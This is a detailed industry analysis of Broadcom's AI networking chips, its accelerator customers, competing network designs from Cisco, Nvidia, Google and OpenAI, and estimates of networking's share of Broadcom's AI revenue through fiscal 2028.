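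Meta was also developing "Hyperports" in October 2025, which suggests it plans to use Jericho 4. In June 2026, Tan said Jericho 3 and Jericho 4 were used in the world's largest deployments of this kind "at multiple hyperscalers" (VectorShift's transcript). He didn't distinguish between the two generations. Broadcom was only sampling Jericho 4 at its launch and expected it to reach production switches in early 2026, so Jericho 3 probably made up most of the installed equipment.

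### Cisco's router and Nvidia's case against deep buffers

Cisco takes a similar approach to Broadcom's. It introduced its P200 chip and 8223 router on 8 October 2025, when the first units were already shipping to hyperscalers (Cisco, 2025). A single P200 is enough for a 51.2 Tb/s router. The chip has a deep buffer that all ports share, and it encrypts traffic at full speed. The Next Platform inferred from Broadcom's images that the all-Ethernet version of Jericho 4 carries 25.6 Tb/s, which would give Cisco twice the capacity per chip. But Hertz (2025), in *Broadcom Reveals Ethernet Fabric Router IC for Distributed AI Computing*, reports that a single router can carry up to 51.2 Tb/s.

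Cisco argues that routers still need deep buffers even with good congestion control, because a failed link can suddenly push its traffic onto others. It also says the 8223 uses 65% less power than Cisco's own 2023 router, which needed 92 chips.

Nvidia, by contrast, argues in *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories* that deep buffers add long and unpredictable delays, which hold up every accelerator in a synchronised exchange. Its Spectrum-XGS technology uses the same switches and network cards between sites as inside them, and Nvidia's current switch chip has only 160 megabytes of packet memory. The cards and switches take the distance to the destination into account when they set sending speeds and choose paths.

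In a storage test, Nvidia measured an average delay of more than 500 microseconds through deep-buffer switches, compared with 0.3 microseconds through its own. Light takes about 500 microseconds to travel 100 kilometres through optical fibre. An 800-gigabit-per-second port takes the same time to send 50 megabytes, so a queue of that size would explain the delay. A deep buffer allows such a queue to form but doesn't force every packet to wait in one.

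Nvidia's best result for Spectrum-XGS is an all-reduce speed 1.9 times that of "off-the-shelf Ethernet" between sites 10 kilometres apart. Nvidia doesn't name the equipment it compared against, and 10 kilometres is a much easier test than 100. The result supports the case for better congestion control, but it doesn't show that deep buffers are unnecessary on longer links.

A sender 100 kilometres away needs at least a millisecond to learn of a new queue and have its response take effect. Scazzariello and colleagues, some of whom work at Nvidia, simulated data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. A 250-megabyte transfer arrived during a large all-to-all exchange between accelerators at the destination. The local switch's buffer overflowed and about 91% of the transfer was lost, so the transfer took 32.5 milliseconds instead of 19.8.

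Their paper calls absorbing such bursts "unavoidable", which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's marketing. But it doesn't conclude that customers need a chip like Jericho. Deep-buffer switches cost more per port, use more power and have to be large enough for the worst case. The researchers instead send overflowing packets to spare memory in network cards or servers at the destination, then release them when the congestion clears. In simulated training, this shortened each full training step by up to about 5%.

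A network can also accept some packet loss. Remote direct memory access over Ethernet needs a lossless network mainly with older network cards, although Broadcom's Amir Sheffer told Hertz that it "must be lossless, otherwise it doesn't work". A card like Thor Ultra resends only the missing packets, but resending them across 100 kilometres takes at least a millisecond each time, so avoiding loss is still worthwhile.

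Deep buffers are therefore the safer choice for long links with unpredictable traffic, and Meta and Microsoft have used them at large scale. Nvidia's approach looks more competitive over shorter distances, or where one company controls the cards and switches at both ends.

### The size of the market

Broadcom doesn't publish revenue for Jericho, and the available market estimates combine links between data centres ("scale-across") with other equipment. Dell'Oro Group, a market research firm, includes them in its forecast for all switches that connect accelerators, and expects annual sales of these switches to exceed $100 billion by 2030 (*AI Back-End Switch Market Will Push Past $100 Billion by 2030*, 2026). Dell'Oro reported that scale-out and scale-across together made up most Ethernet sales in this market in the second quarter of 2026, but didn't give separate figures for each.

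The neighbouring markets for high-end routers and optical transport equipment give a rough sense of scale. Signal Integrity Journal's *High End Router Market to Surpass $15 Billion by 2030* reports a Dell'Oro forecast that also covers routers for telephone and internet companies. In July 2026, Dell'Oro raised its outlook for high-end routers, and it raised core routers the most because of links between data centres. It also expects sales of optical transport equipment, which sends data over long-distance fibre, to grow 16% to more than $18 billion in 2026, according to Converge Digest's *Dell'Oro* (2026).

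These figures are for finished equipment, and chip suppliers receive only part of the money. The figures support Broadcom's view that demand for links between data centres is growing quickly, but they don't show how much Jericho adds to its AI networking revenue.

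## Who buys the networking chips

Broadcom sells networking chips for clusters of the XPUs it helps design, and for clusters of GPUs or other companies' accelerators. It doesn't publish how much revenue each kind of cluster brings in. In June 2026, Tan told analysts that Broadcom was "shipping a lot of networking to non-XPU" clusters, and that this helped explain why networking's share of AI revenue was unusually high (VectorShift's transcript).

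Broadcom's XPU customers get most of the attention because the company announces their plans in gigawatts. But the number of switch chips per gigawatt of accelerators varies. OpenAI's racks contain many switch chips, while a Google TPU pod needs them only for data that leaves the pod.

### What the XPU customers have agreed to buy

Broadcom has six XPU customers, and Tan said in September that four of them were "just simply going to be huge" (StatementDog's transcript). The table shows the status of those four at the time.

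| Customer | Planned deployments | Networking in the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Tens of billions of dollars of TPUs a year; no gigawatt figure | Networking and other components for AI racks, up to 2031 |
| Anthropic | 1 GW in 2026, 5 GW in 2027, 10 GW more in 2028 | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | 1.3 GW in 2027, over 5 GW in 2028 | Broadcom Ethernet for scale-up and scale-out |
| Meta | 3 GW through 2028 | Included in the first 1 GW order |

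OpenAI has contractually committed to the 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, but Tan said only that Broadcom has "line of sight" to the 2028 deployments for Anthropic and OpenAI.

**Google** signed two agreements with Broadcom, which Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026) disclosed on 6 April. One covers the development and supply of future TPUs. The other, a Supply Assurance Agreement, covers "networking and other components" for Google's next AI racks. The filing doesn't limit the second agreement to racks with TPUs that Broadcom designed, so Broadcom could also sell networking parts for racks with a competitor's accelerators. According to Tan, Broadcom supplies one of Google's two eighth-generation chips, the TPU 8i, while MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, is responsible for the other, the TPU 8t. The filing doesn't list the components, so it's unclear whether they include switch chips.

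**Anthropic** will get about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity "through Broadcom" starting in 2027, according to the same filing, but its use of that capacity depends on its "continued commercial success". Tan gave a higher figure of 5 gigawatts in June, and in September he said he expected Anthropic to deploy all of it in 2027.

**OpenAI** has made the clearest commitment to using Broadcom's networking equipment. Its October 2025 agreement covers 10 gigawatts through 2029, and the racks will connect entirely through Broadcom's Ethernet products, as Converge Digest reported.

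**Meta** agreed in April to buy several generations of its MTIA accelerators from Broadcom. Broadcom will start delivering the 1-gigawatt order in the second half of 2027, but it expected to ship some production MTIA chips earlier, in the quarter that ended around the start of November 2026. MTIA racks use switched Ethernet for scale-up, so Meta's accelerator orders should lead to switch sales too.

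Tan didn't name the other two customers. By June they had placed orders worth $6 billion.

### How Google connects its TPUs

In Google's usual layout, the torus, TPUs connect directly to their neighbours. The building block is a cube of 64 TPUs, four along each edge, according to XPU.pub. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 TPUs, each linked through that face to a TPU in another cube, so 96 links leave the cube. BestHub's *Google’s TPU v7* also gives 96 optical modules for a rack of 64 seventh-generation Ironwood TPUs, which works out at 1.5 per TPU.

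Optical circuit switches, which contain no Tomahawk chips, carry these links and join the cubes into a torus of up to 9,216 Ironwood TPUs. TPU 8t uses the same kind of network for 9,600 TPUs. Google can change the light paths to divide a pod into smaller groups or replace a failed TPU with a spare, as ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains.

A torus is slow when distant TPUs have to exchange data. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the example of 1,024 TPUs arranged 8 by 8 by 16. Each row wraps around into a ring, so the farthest TPU is halfway around along each dimension, and a message needs 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops to reach it. Mixture-of-experts models send tokens all over the pod, so those tokens often need many hops.

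Google therefore gave TPU 8i, its chip for serving models, a different network called Boardfly:

- Four TPUs share a board.
- Copper cables connect each of eight boards directly to the other seven, forming a group of 32 TPUs.
- Optical circuit switches connect up to 36 groups.

No message needs more than seven hops. TPU 8i also has a circuit that combines results from different processors during an exchange. Tomahawk Ultra can do similar work inside a switch.

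Boardfly has no packet switches either. Broadcom should therefore sell few or no scale-up switches for the 5 gigawatts of TPU 8i that Tan expects Anthropic to deploy in 2027, even though that deployment would make Anthropic its largest XPU customer. Broadcom could still sell lasers and DSPs for the optical links between groups.

### Where Ethernet switches enter a TPU cluster

Packet switches carry the traffic between pods. Earlier TPUs used Google's general data centre network for this, but TPU 8t has a dedicated scale-out network called Virgo. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) describes two layers of high-radix (many-port) switches, divided into independent planes. Virgo can connect 134,000 TPUs, with a total bandwidth of up to 47 petabits (47,000 terabits) per second between the two halves of the network. Google's older Jupiter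 network still handles storage and the links between sites.

If Google built Virgo with chips with the capacity of Tomahawk 6, it would need roughly 1,400 to 2,800 of them, or one for every 49 to 97 TPUs. The range is wide because the 47 petabits could include traffic in one direction or both.

Virgo should still increase Google's demand for switch chips. It gives each TPU up to four times the scale-out bandwidth of the previous generation, while the capacity of the largest switch chips has only doubled. So Google would need up to twice as many switch chips per TPU, minus whatever it saves by using fewer network layers.

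Google doesn't name the maker of Virgo's switch chips. Broadcom is the most likely supplier, given the April agreement and Kawwas' statement that nearly all of its hyperscale XPU customers had deployed Tomahawk 6. But Google could use more than one supplier.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño racks

OpenAI designed Jalapeño, its first custom accelerator, with Broadcom to serve models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) calls the network "integral to the architecture" because a large scale-up group can keep an entire request within one connected system.

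ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports from OpenAI's conference talk that the company's Jalapeno accelerators are connected by two networks, both using Broadcom's Tomahawk 6. The first gives each accelerator 600 gigabytes per second (4.8 Tb/s) to the other 127 in its rack, which suits tensor parallelism. The second gives each one 200 gigabytes per second (1.6 Tb/s) to a larger group of 2,048, which suits traffic between experts.

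*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives the most detailed description of the racks. In each rack, six switch trays with one Tomahawk 6 each connect the accelerators over copper cables. Two more trays connect the rack to the other 15 racks, and Shan and colleagues think each of these trays contains two Tomahawk 6 chips.

The bandwidth figures support their estimate. Inside the rack, 128 accelerators at 4.8 Tb/s each need 614.4 Tb/s, exactly the capacity of six chips. For the larger group, the accelerators send 204.8 Tb/s to the switches, which need another 204.8 Tb/s for the links that leave the rack. The total is 409.6 Tb/s, the capacity of four chips.

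A rack would therefore contain ten Tomahawk 6 chips, or one for every 12.8 accelerators. That is roughly four to eight times as many chips per accelerator as in the Virgo estimate, although Jalapeño uses the chips for scale-up and TPU 8t uses them for scale-out.

The accelerator rack and its companion rack of ordinary processors together draw about 160 kilowatts. If all of OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts went to such pairs, the pairs would need about 81,000 Tomahawk 6 chips. Cooling and other equipment will use some of the power, so the real number should be lower, but it is still a large order from a single customer.

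Shan and colleagues think OpenAI also buys fewer networking chips by linking racks through optical circuit switches instead of a second tier of Tomahawks, which would have added two more chips per rack. These links still need a 1.6 Tb/s optical module for each accelerator, so Broadcom may gain some optical sales.

Most of these orders may come late in 2027. OpenAI planned to begin deploying Jalapeño by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of the output near the end of the year.

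### GPU clusters with Broadcom switches

Buying Nvidia's GPUs doesn't commit a company to Nvidia's Ethernet switches. SemiAnalysis wrote that hyperscalers were choosing Tomahawk 5 for large H100 clusters because of a flaw in Nvidia's competing Spectrum-X. A newer and better-documented example is the multi-plane network that OpenAI and Microsoft use for training. Araujo and colleagues list four systems:

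| Accelerators | Network cards | Switch chips | Scale described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 | Nvidia ConnectX-8 | Nvidia Spectrum-4 and Broadcom Tomahawk 5 | Training jobs on 50,000 and 75,000 GPUs |
| Nvidia GB200 | Nvidia ConnectX-8 | Nvidia Spectrum-5 | Test on 42,000 GPUs |
| AMD MI355 | AMD Pollara | Broadcom Tomahawk 5 | Test system with 64 GPUs |
| Nvidia RTX 6000 | Broadcom Thor Ultra | Broadcom Tomahawk 5 | Small test system |

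A two-tier network for 75,000 GPUs at 800 gigabits per second each needs about 3,500 chips of 51.2 Tb/s, by the earlier formula. Araujo and colleagues don't say how many of the switches in the mixed cluster came from Broadcom. Both large clusters use Nvidia's network cards, and Thor Ultra appears only in a small test system. This suggests that GPU clusters have so far been a better market for Tomahawk than for Thor Ultra.

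The AMD system is too small to be commercially important, but it shows that Tomahawk 5 can serve a cluster in which another company makes both the GPUs and the cards.

These clusters also make it easier to replace one company's switches with another's. OpenAI turned off dynamic routing, the usual way for switches to find new routes after a failure. Instead, the sending network card chooses the whole path and writes it into the packet's address. Each switch reads the next entry and forwards the packet along a fixed route.

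If a switch fails, the cards route traffic around it. During the 75,000-GPU job, an upper-tier switch stopped forwarding packets. Training slowed briefly while the cards found other paths. Restarting the switch took two minutes and had no visible effect on the job.

Having network cards choose the paths data takes is good for OpenAI but less good for Broadcom, which advertises the ability of its Tomahawk chips to choose good paths. Customers then have less reason to pay extra for that ability, so capacity, power use, price and delivery dates matter more. Broadcom still benefits from having delivered Tomahawk 6 early.

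### The companies between Broadcom and the operator

Most operators can't install a bare switch chip, so an equipment maker such as Arista builds it into a switch with power supplies, cooling and ports, and adds the software that runs it. For the OpenAI clusters, Arista updated its Tomahawk 5 software to support the new kind of forwarding. Celestica, a contract manufacturer, worked with OpenAI on the design of the Jalapeño system.

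Futuriom's *Broadcom Chip Advances Ethernet for AI* (2025) reported that Arista and Juniper were preparing products based on Tomahawk 6. Arista's AI switches work with any company's GPUs and network cards, so a chip that Broadcom sells to Arista may end up in an XPU or a GPU cluster. Futuriom also wrote that Spectrum-X was becoming firmly established among customers who had previously used InfiniBand. These customers already bought their networks from Nvidia, so they may be the hardest for Broadcom and its partners to win.

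By selling chips to equipment makers, Broadcom reaches many buyers without building a complete product for each one. But it gives up the revenue from the finished switch, and the equipment makers can also offer other companies' chips.

### Dependence on a few customers

Tan told analysts in September that the six XPU customers wanted about 30 gigawatts in fiscal 2027 and 2028 combined, though he expected somewhat less to go into operation in that time. Anthropic and OpenAI account for just over 21 of the 30 gigawatts, or about 70%. Google accounts for only part of the rest, though it has worked with Broadcom on TPUs for a decade.

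Broadcom's networking business depends less on accelerator orders because it also sells chips for GPU clusters. If OpenAI delayed Jalapeño and bought more Nvidia GPUs, Broadcom would lose accelerator revenue but might still supply switches. OpenAI says it will continue to use Nvidia's accelerators widely.

But this protection is limited because some companies buy both kinds of cluster. A fall in OpenAI's spending could reduce Broadcom's sales of Jalapeño chips, the switches in Jalapeño racks and the switches for Nvidia GPUs at once.

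Large customers can also use Broadcom's accelerators to bargain with Nvidia, and presumably Nvidia's to bargain with Broadcom. SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia GPUs before deploying any TPUs, because it could credibly threaten to buy TPUs instead. A customer may therefore benefit from announcing a plan to deploy accelerators even if it never deploys all of them.

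### Second suppliers and customers' own designs

Tan acknowledged in June that Google would want "some diversity of sources" for its accelerators. In September he argued that Broadcom's lead is hard to match, because it was already shipping TPU 8i while MediaTek's chip, though started earlier, was not yet shipping. That is a fair point about this generation, but Google has still given MediaTek experience working on a TPU.

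Customers already use more than one supplier for switches. The OpenAI cluster contains Nvidia and Broadcom chips, Meta has designed versions of its new switch for both, and Cisco's G300 will give buyers another chip with the same capacity as Tomahawk 6. Broadcom can remain the largest supplier, but it will find it harder to raise prices.

The greater threat may come from customers who design networks that need fewer switch chips. Google has been doing this for years. According to SemiAnalysis, Google set out to remove the top layer of packet switches from its data centres, partly because it had to replace that layer each time network speeds doubled. Each new generation of Broadcom's Tomahawk chip had brought a wave of spending on these upgrades. The direct links between Google's TPUs reduce the need for packet switches even further, and OpenAI's optical switches also replace some of them.

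Any of these companies can reduce Broadcom's sales without developing its own version of Tomahawk. It can keep buying the best available switch chip but use it in fewer places.

### Financing for Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI can't pay for their planned deployments from their current cash flow, so in June 2026 Broadcom set up a financing platform with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. The three partners aim to finance more than 20 gigawatts for the two AI companies by the end of 2028. That is nearly all the capacity Broadcom CEO Hock Tan expects the two to deploy by then, though he said the arrangements would differ from site to site.

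The first part, worth $35 billion, pays for Anthropic's 1 gigawatt in 2026. Outside investors provide the money, but Broadcom may give residual value guarantees, under which it would pay investors part of the difference if the equipment is later worth less than an agreed amount.

An analyst on the September call said Broadcom had reported a maximum exposure of about $29 billion on this first part in its latest quarterly filing. Amie Thuener, Broadcom's chief financial officer, confirmed that the disclosed figures were still correct and called the guarantees low risk.

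The maximum is a worst case rather than an expected loss, but it is still large. Broadcom could probably survive one such loss, since it had $24 billion in cash at the end of the quarter and generated $13.7 billion of free cash flow during it. It couldn't safely give the same guarantee for 20 gigawatts, because the maximum loss would total $580 billion. Thuener declined to give an overall limit and said Broadcom would judge each deal separately.

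The guarantees also make it riskier for Broadcom to depend on these customers. If demand for AI services fell sharply, Anthropic and OpenAI would probably order fewer accelerators and networking chips. Used equipment would lose value at the same time, so Broadcom might have to pay investors while its sales were falling.

Tan said in September that Anthropic was "well on its way to an IPO" and that this would change its credit standing. But at $35 billion per gigawatt, the 5 gigawatts planned for 2027 would cost $175 billion, so Anthropic will need a great deal of outside money.

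Tan argues that the investment makes sense because each gigawatt could bring an AI company $30 billion of revenue a year. At that rate, revenue would exceed the $35 billion investment in about 14 months, before electricity, staff and other costs. The estimate depends on customers continuing to buy AI services at good prices while the industry rapidly adds capacity.

Customers that have the money could still face delays. Tan said the availability of land, power and finished buildings determines when customers can use the chips, and that Broadcom checks this with each customer before making a forecast. A late building would delay the switches and optical parts as well as the accelerators, since a customer has little use for networking parts without accelerators, or for accelerators without networking parts.

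## Networking's share of AI revenue through 2026, and the outlook to 2028

Networking and accelerator sales depend on the same building sites but haven't grown at the same pace. Broadcom's AI revenue rose from $8.4 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2026 to $16.7 billion in the third. Networking supplied more than half of the growth in the second quarter but almost none in the third.

### Estimated networking revenue by quarter

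Broadcom reports its total AI revenue every quarter. Its executives often tell analysts what share came from networking or from custom accelerators, usually as a round number. The table below converts those shares into billions of dollars, so the last two columns are estimates. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Fiscal quarter | AI revenue | Networking's share | Networking | Custom accelerators |
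|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 4.1 | 43% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Q2 2025 | 4.4 | about 40% | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Q3 2025 | 5.2 | 35% | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Q4 2025 | 6.5 | 28–43% | 1.8–2.8 | 3.7–4.7 |
| **Fiscal 2025** | **20** | **35–40%** | **7.2–8.2** | **12–13** |
| Q1 2026 | 8.4 | a third | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Q2 2026 | 10.8 | almost 40% | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Q3 2026 | 16.7 | 27% | 4.5 | 12.2 |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | 21.7 | 25–39% | 5.5–8.4 | 13.3–16.2 |
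| **Fiscal 2026 (forecast)** | **58** | **30–35%** | **17–20** | **38–41** |

The third-quarter shares come from Tan's figures for accelerators, 65% in 2025 (Alpha Spread's transcript) and 73% in 2026 (StatementDog's). AI revenue for the last quarter of fiscal 2025 was $6.5 billion, according to AlphaStreet's *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. The range for networking in that quarter assumes that networking revenue was between the previous quarter's $1.8 billion and the next quarter's $2.8 billion.

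The estimates in the table are close to the growth rates Tan gave in September 2026. He said that networking revenue was up "over 2.5 times" in a year and accelerator shipments over 3.5 times. The estimates give 2.5 and 3.6.

### Why networking rose first and accelerators later

Networking revenue stayed close to $1.8 billion for the first three quarters of fiscal 2025, then reached $4.3 billion by the second quarter of fiscal 2026. In that quarter it was 54% higher than three months earlier, while accelerator revenue was up only 16%. The pattern then reversed. In the third quarter, accelerator revenue rose 88% and networking about 4%. (If "almost 40%" meant 38%, networking rose 10%, which is still far behind.)

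Timing probably explains part of the jump in networking revenue in the spring of 2026. In December 2025, Tan told analysts that customers were building their data centre infrastructure before deploying accelerators. Broadcom then had more than $10 billion of orders for AI switches, and he said its products took six months to a year to deliver. Broadcom would therefore have started delivering orders from the autumn of 2025 the following spring.

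A single accelerator order also had a large effect on networking's share. In September 2025, Tan said Broadcom had received more than $10 billion of orders from a new customer and expected to finish delivering them in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. He later identified the customer as Anthropic and the product as Ironwood TPUs. Broadcom shipped Ironwood in high volume to Anthropic and Google that quarter, and its accelerator revenue rose by $5.7 billion. These TPUs need no scale-up switches, so a big delivery lowers networking's share even when networking sales are healthy.

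If networking's share fell because customers bought their networks early, it should recover as they start on the next round of data centres. If it fell mainly because of TPUs, it should stay low for as long as Anthropic is Broadcom's largest accelerator customer, which Tan expects it to be in 2027 and 2028. Both probably contributed, but the effect of TPUs will last longer.

The December order book also offers rare evidence of which products make up networking revenue. AI switches accounted for about $10 billion, or 14%, of the $73 billion in AI orders. In the following three quarters, networking as a whole made up 27% to 40% of AI revenue. Either customers ordered many more switches after December, or other networking parts, such as DSPs, lasers and PCI Express switches, bring in roughly as much revenue as Ethernet switches.

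### How Tan's expectations changed

Tan had already told analysts in September 2025 to expect networking to be "a declining percentage" of AI revenue in 2026. He reasoned that Broadcom would sell both accelerators and networking to its XPU customers, whose number had just risen from three to four, while networking sales to everyone else would become a smaller part of the total.

He was right about the year as a whole. Based on the midpoint of each range in the table, networking's share fell from about 38% in fiscal 2025 to about 32% in fiscal 2026. But his March forecast that it would rise to 40% in the second quarter was also accurate.

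In June, Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs asked whether the share would fall again as customers' accelerator programmes grew. Tan described 40% as "where stars align", with strong networking sales to XPU customers and to GPU clusters at the same time (VectorShift's transcript). He thought the share would probably go no higher, and that around 30% was more likely in future. The share was 27% in the next quarter.

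By September he expected networking revenue to grow "just as fast as XPUs over the next few years". This is compatible with his June answer, though it sounds more optimistic. If networking settles at around 30% of AI revenue and then grows at the same rate as accelerators, its share will stay the same.

Neither statement supports the idea that networking is becoming a steadily larger part of Broadcom's AI business, although the March call could easily give that impression. Networking revenue is growing very fast, but accelerators brought in most of the growth in fiscal 2026.

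### The fourth-quarter forecast

For the quarter that ended around the start of November 2026, Broadcom forecast AI revenue of $21.7 billion, 30% more than in the third quarter. Tan expected networking and accelerator revenue each to triple from a year earlier.

He must have been rounding, because three times $6.5 billion is only $19.5 billion. To reach $21.7 billion, the two businesses together have to grow to 3.3 times their size a year earlier.

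If networking revenue was $2.3 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2025, the middle of the range, tripling would bring it to $6.9 billion. That would be about 50% more than in the third quarter, while accelerator revenue would grow by about 20%. Networking's share of AI revenue would therefore rise again, from 27% in the third quarter to 32% of the forecast total. The share would fall only if the year-earlier networking figure was less than about $1.95 billion.

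Broadcom plans to report the actual results on 9 December. Its forecasts for the next quarter have been reliable this year, at least for total AI revenue:

| Fiscal 2026 | Forecast, $ billion | Result, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Q2 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| Q3 | 16.0 | 16.7 |

Total AI revenue close to $21.7 billion would therefore not be surprising. Networking's share is harder to predict, but networking revenue near $7 billion would be good evidence that the third quarter's pause was mostly due to timing.

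### Applying the share to the forecasts for 2027 and 2028

In September, Tan forecast AI revenue of about $115 billion for fiscal 2027 and $230 billion for fiscal 2028, so he expects it to double each year. He didn't forecast networking revenue separately, so the next table estimates it from three possible shares of AI revenue: the third quarter's 27%, the 30% Tan mentioned in June, and the estimated 32% for fiscal 2026.

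| Networking's share | Fiscal 2027, $ billion | Fiscal 2028, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 31 | 62 |
| 30% | 35 | 69 |
| 32% | 37 | 74 |

These figures depend on three assumptions: Broadcom meets both of its AI forecasts, networking's share stays the same for two years, and the forecasts cover all of Broadcom's AI customers. Tan presented the forecasts as total AI revenue, but in answering a question about them he spoke of chips for the six XPU customers. If he meant only those six, sales for other companies' GPU clusters would add to the forecast revenue.

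The 27% row doesn't quite fit what Tan said about growth. Networking revenue was probably about $18.5 billion in fiscal 2026, so $31 billion would be a 68% increase, while accelerator revenue would more than double. For both to double from their fiscal 2026 totals, networking's share would have to stay near 32%. Tan didn't say which period he was counting from, so 27% remains possible.

At 27% to 30% of forecast AI revenue, networking would bring in about the same amount in 2027 as the $33 billion implied in March. Tan's forecast for total AI revenue has risen by about $15 billion since then, but networking's share has fallen, so nearly all of the increase comes from accelerators.

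### How fast Broadcom has to grow

The fiscal 2027 forecast requires less growth than the annual total suggests, because Broadcom's AI revenue is already much higher than at the start of fiscal 2026. If AI revenue was $21.7 billion in the fourth quarter, it needs to grow by about 12% a quarter to reach $115 billion in fiscal 2027. Nvidia expects similar growth in the short term, with revenue rising from $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 to close to $130 billion in the next (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

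Reaching $230 billion in fiscal 2028 would be harder. After a year of steady 12% growth, Broadcom would have to grow by about 23% a quarter. Tan said in June that deliveries in 2027 would come mostly in the second half. If so, fiscal 2028 would start from a higher level and require less growth, and a slow start to fiscal 2027 wouldn't disprove the forecast.

On the steady path, AI revenue would be about $24 billion in the first quarter of fiscal 2027, a useful comparison for Broadcom's forecast for that quarter. The annual forecasts may not change in December, since Thuener, the finance chief, said Broadcom didn't intend to update them every quarter.

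### Revenue per gigawatt

Tan's comments on gigawatts make the forecasts harder to interpret. On a September call, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon added up the customers' plans and got about 10 gigawatts for 2027 and 20 for 2028. He divided the revenue forecasts by those totals and got $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt. Tan seemed to accept the figure, responding that XPUs cost less than half as much as GPUs. But later on the call, he said Broadcom's products were worth $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt.

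The revenue forecasts and the per-gigawatt figure can't both be right if customers deploy everything they have planned. The two forecasts add up to $345 billion, which at $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt corresponds to only 12 to 17 gigawatts. That is about half of 30 gigawatts, while Tan expected only "somewhat less" than 30 to go into operation in those two years. Either he has left a wide margin for delays, which would make the forecasts cautious, or Broadcom earns less per gigawatt than he said, in which case the forecasts would depend on nearly all the planned sites opening on time.

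By the earlier estimate of nearly $4 billion per gigawatt, all the networking equipment for 10 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2027, not just the chips, would cost about $38 billion. Yet Broadcom alone would be selling $31 billion to $35 billion of chips and components.

Broadcom can't earn that much from those 10 gigawatts unless they need far more networking than estimated. Scale-up switches, which the estimate probably leaves out, could explain some of the difference. The rest would have to come from GPU clusters, so Broadcom probably needs to keep selling a lot of networking to companies that don't buy its accelerators.

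### What could hold sales back

Demand is not the immediate limit on Broadcom's AI growth. In the second quarter of fiscal 2026, customers ordered more than $30 billion of AI chips, nearly three times what Broadcom shipped. Tan said much of this was for later delivery, because customers now know they have to arrange power, buildings and chips well in advance. In September he said demand for fiscal 2027 was higher than the $115 billion forecast.

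A short delay to a site or its power supply could hurt networking sales less than accelerator sales if customers continue to install their networks first. A long delay would hurt both and leave Broadcom with more unsold stock. Its inventory grew from $2.3 billion at the end of fiscal 2025 to $4.5 billion in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. That increase is reasonable given how quickly its sales are growing, but Broadcom is relying on customers being ready for the chips when they are finished.

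Shortages of parts would affect the two businesses differently:

- **Memory.** Accelerators need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory. Tomahawk switches don't use it, although Jericho 4 does. Customers also need ordinary memory for their servers, which Broadcom doesn't necessarily supply.
- **Substrates.** A shortage could limit both accelerators and switches. Broadcom's factory in Singapore is due to start production in fiscal 2027, and Tan said it would address a key part of the bottleneck.
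- **Advanced wafers.** Tomahawk 6 uses a 3-nanometre process, and in December 2025 Tan said Broadcom was seeking more 2-nanometre and 3-nanometre capacity from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips. An accelerator and a switch chip can therefore compete for the same factory capacity.

A memory shortage could raise networking's share for a quarter or two, since Broadcom could keep shipping switches while accelerator shipments were delayed. But customers would soon have no use for more switches, so the higher share wouldn't be a good sign for networking.

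Broadcom seems to have made progress on supply during 2026. In June, Tan said the company had secured wafers and memory for 2026 and 2027 and was working on the next two years. By September, he said it had also secured the supply needed to meet its 2028 forecast. He didn't describe the contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much of this supply is guaranteed.

### Why the mix matters for profit

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the products. In June, Spears, Thuener's predecessor, called Broadcom's networking margins "very rich". Its accelerator margins are lower. Accelerators include expensive memory that Broadcom buys from other companies and sells without its usual margin.

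The change between the second and third quarters gives a rough idea of the gap. Revenue from all of Broadcom's chips, including those unrelated to AI, rose from $15.0 billion to $20.8 billion, while their gross margin fell from 70% to 67%. (Thuener first gave the 67% figure as 76% and corrected it later in the call.) Gross profit therefore rose by $3.4 billion, from $10.5 billion to $13.9 billion, which is 59% of the $5.8 billion in additional revenue.

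Nearly all of the additional revenue came from accelerators. If each product's margin stayed the same, the margin was about 59% on accelerators and about 78% on the rest of the chip business, about half of which is networking.

This is only a rough estimate. The same two margins would give 71% for the third quarter of fiscal 2025, when Broadcom reported 67%, so margins on at least some products have changed since then. But the result agrees with what Spears said. Networking brought in 27% of AI revenue in the third quarter and, at these margins, about a third of AI gross profit.

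The split between networking and accelerators affects total profit less than it affects the margin. If networking's share in fiscal 2027 were 27% instead of 32%, about $5.8 billion of revenue would move from networking to accelerators. Broadcom would lose roughly $1.1 billion of gross profit, while its AI business as a whole would earn more than $70 billion. Whether AI revenue doubles therefore matters much more to shareholders than how it is split.

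Broadcom's explanation for its falling margin also changed. In June, Spears forecast that Broadcom's gross margin would drop from 77% to about 74%. She attributed the drop to the changing mix of chips and software, which has a margin above 90%, and said it wasn't a structural change in chip margins. But software's share of revenue fell only from 32% to 30% in the third quarter. If the chip margin had stayed at 70%, the company's margin would have stayed at about 77%, but it fell to 75% because the chip margin fell.

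In September, Thuener attributed the decline to a growing proportion of XPUs and the increasing amount of memory in them, an explanation that fits the figures better. She expected a company-wide gross margin of about 73% in the fourth quarter, which implies about 66% for chips.

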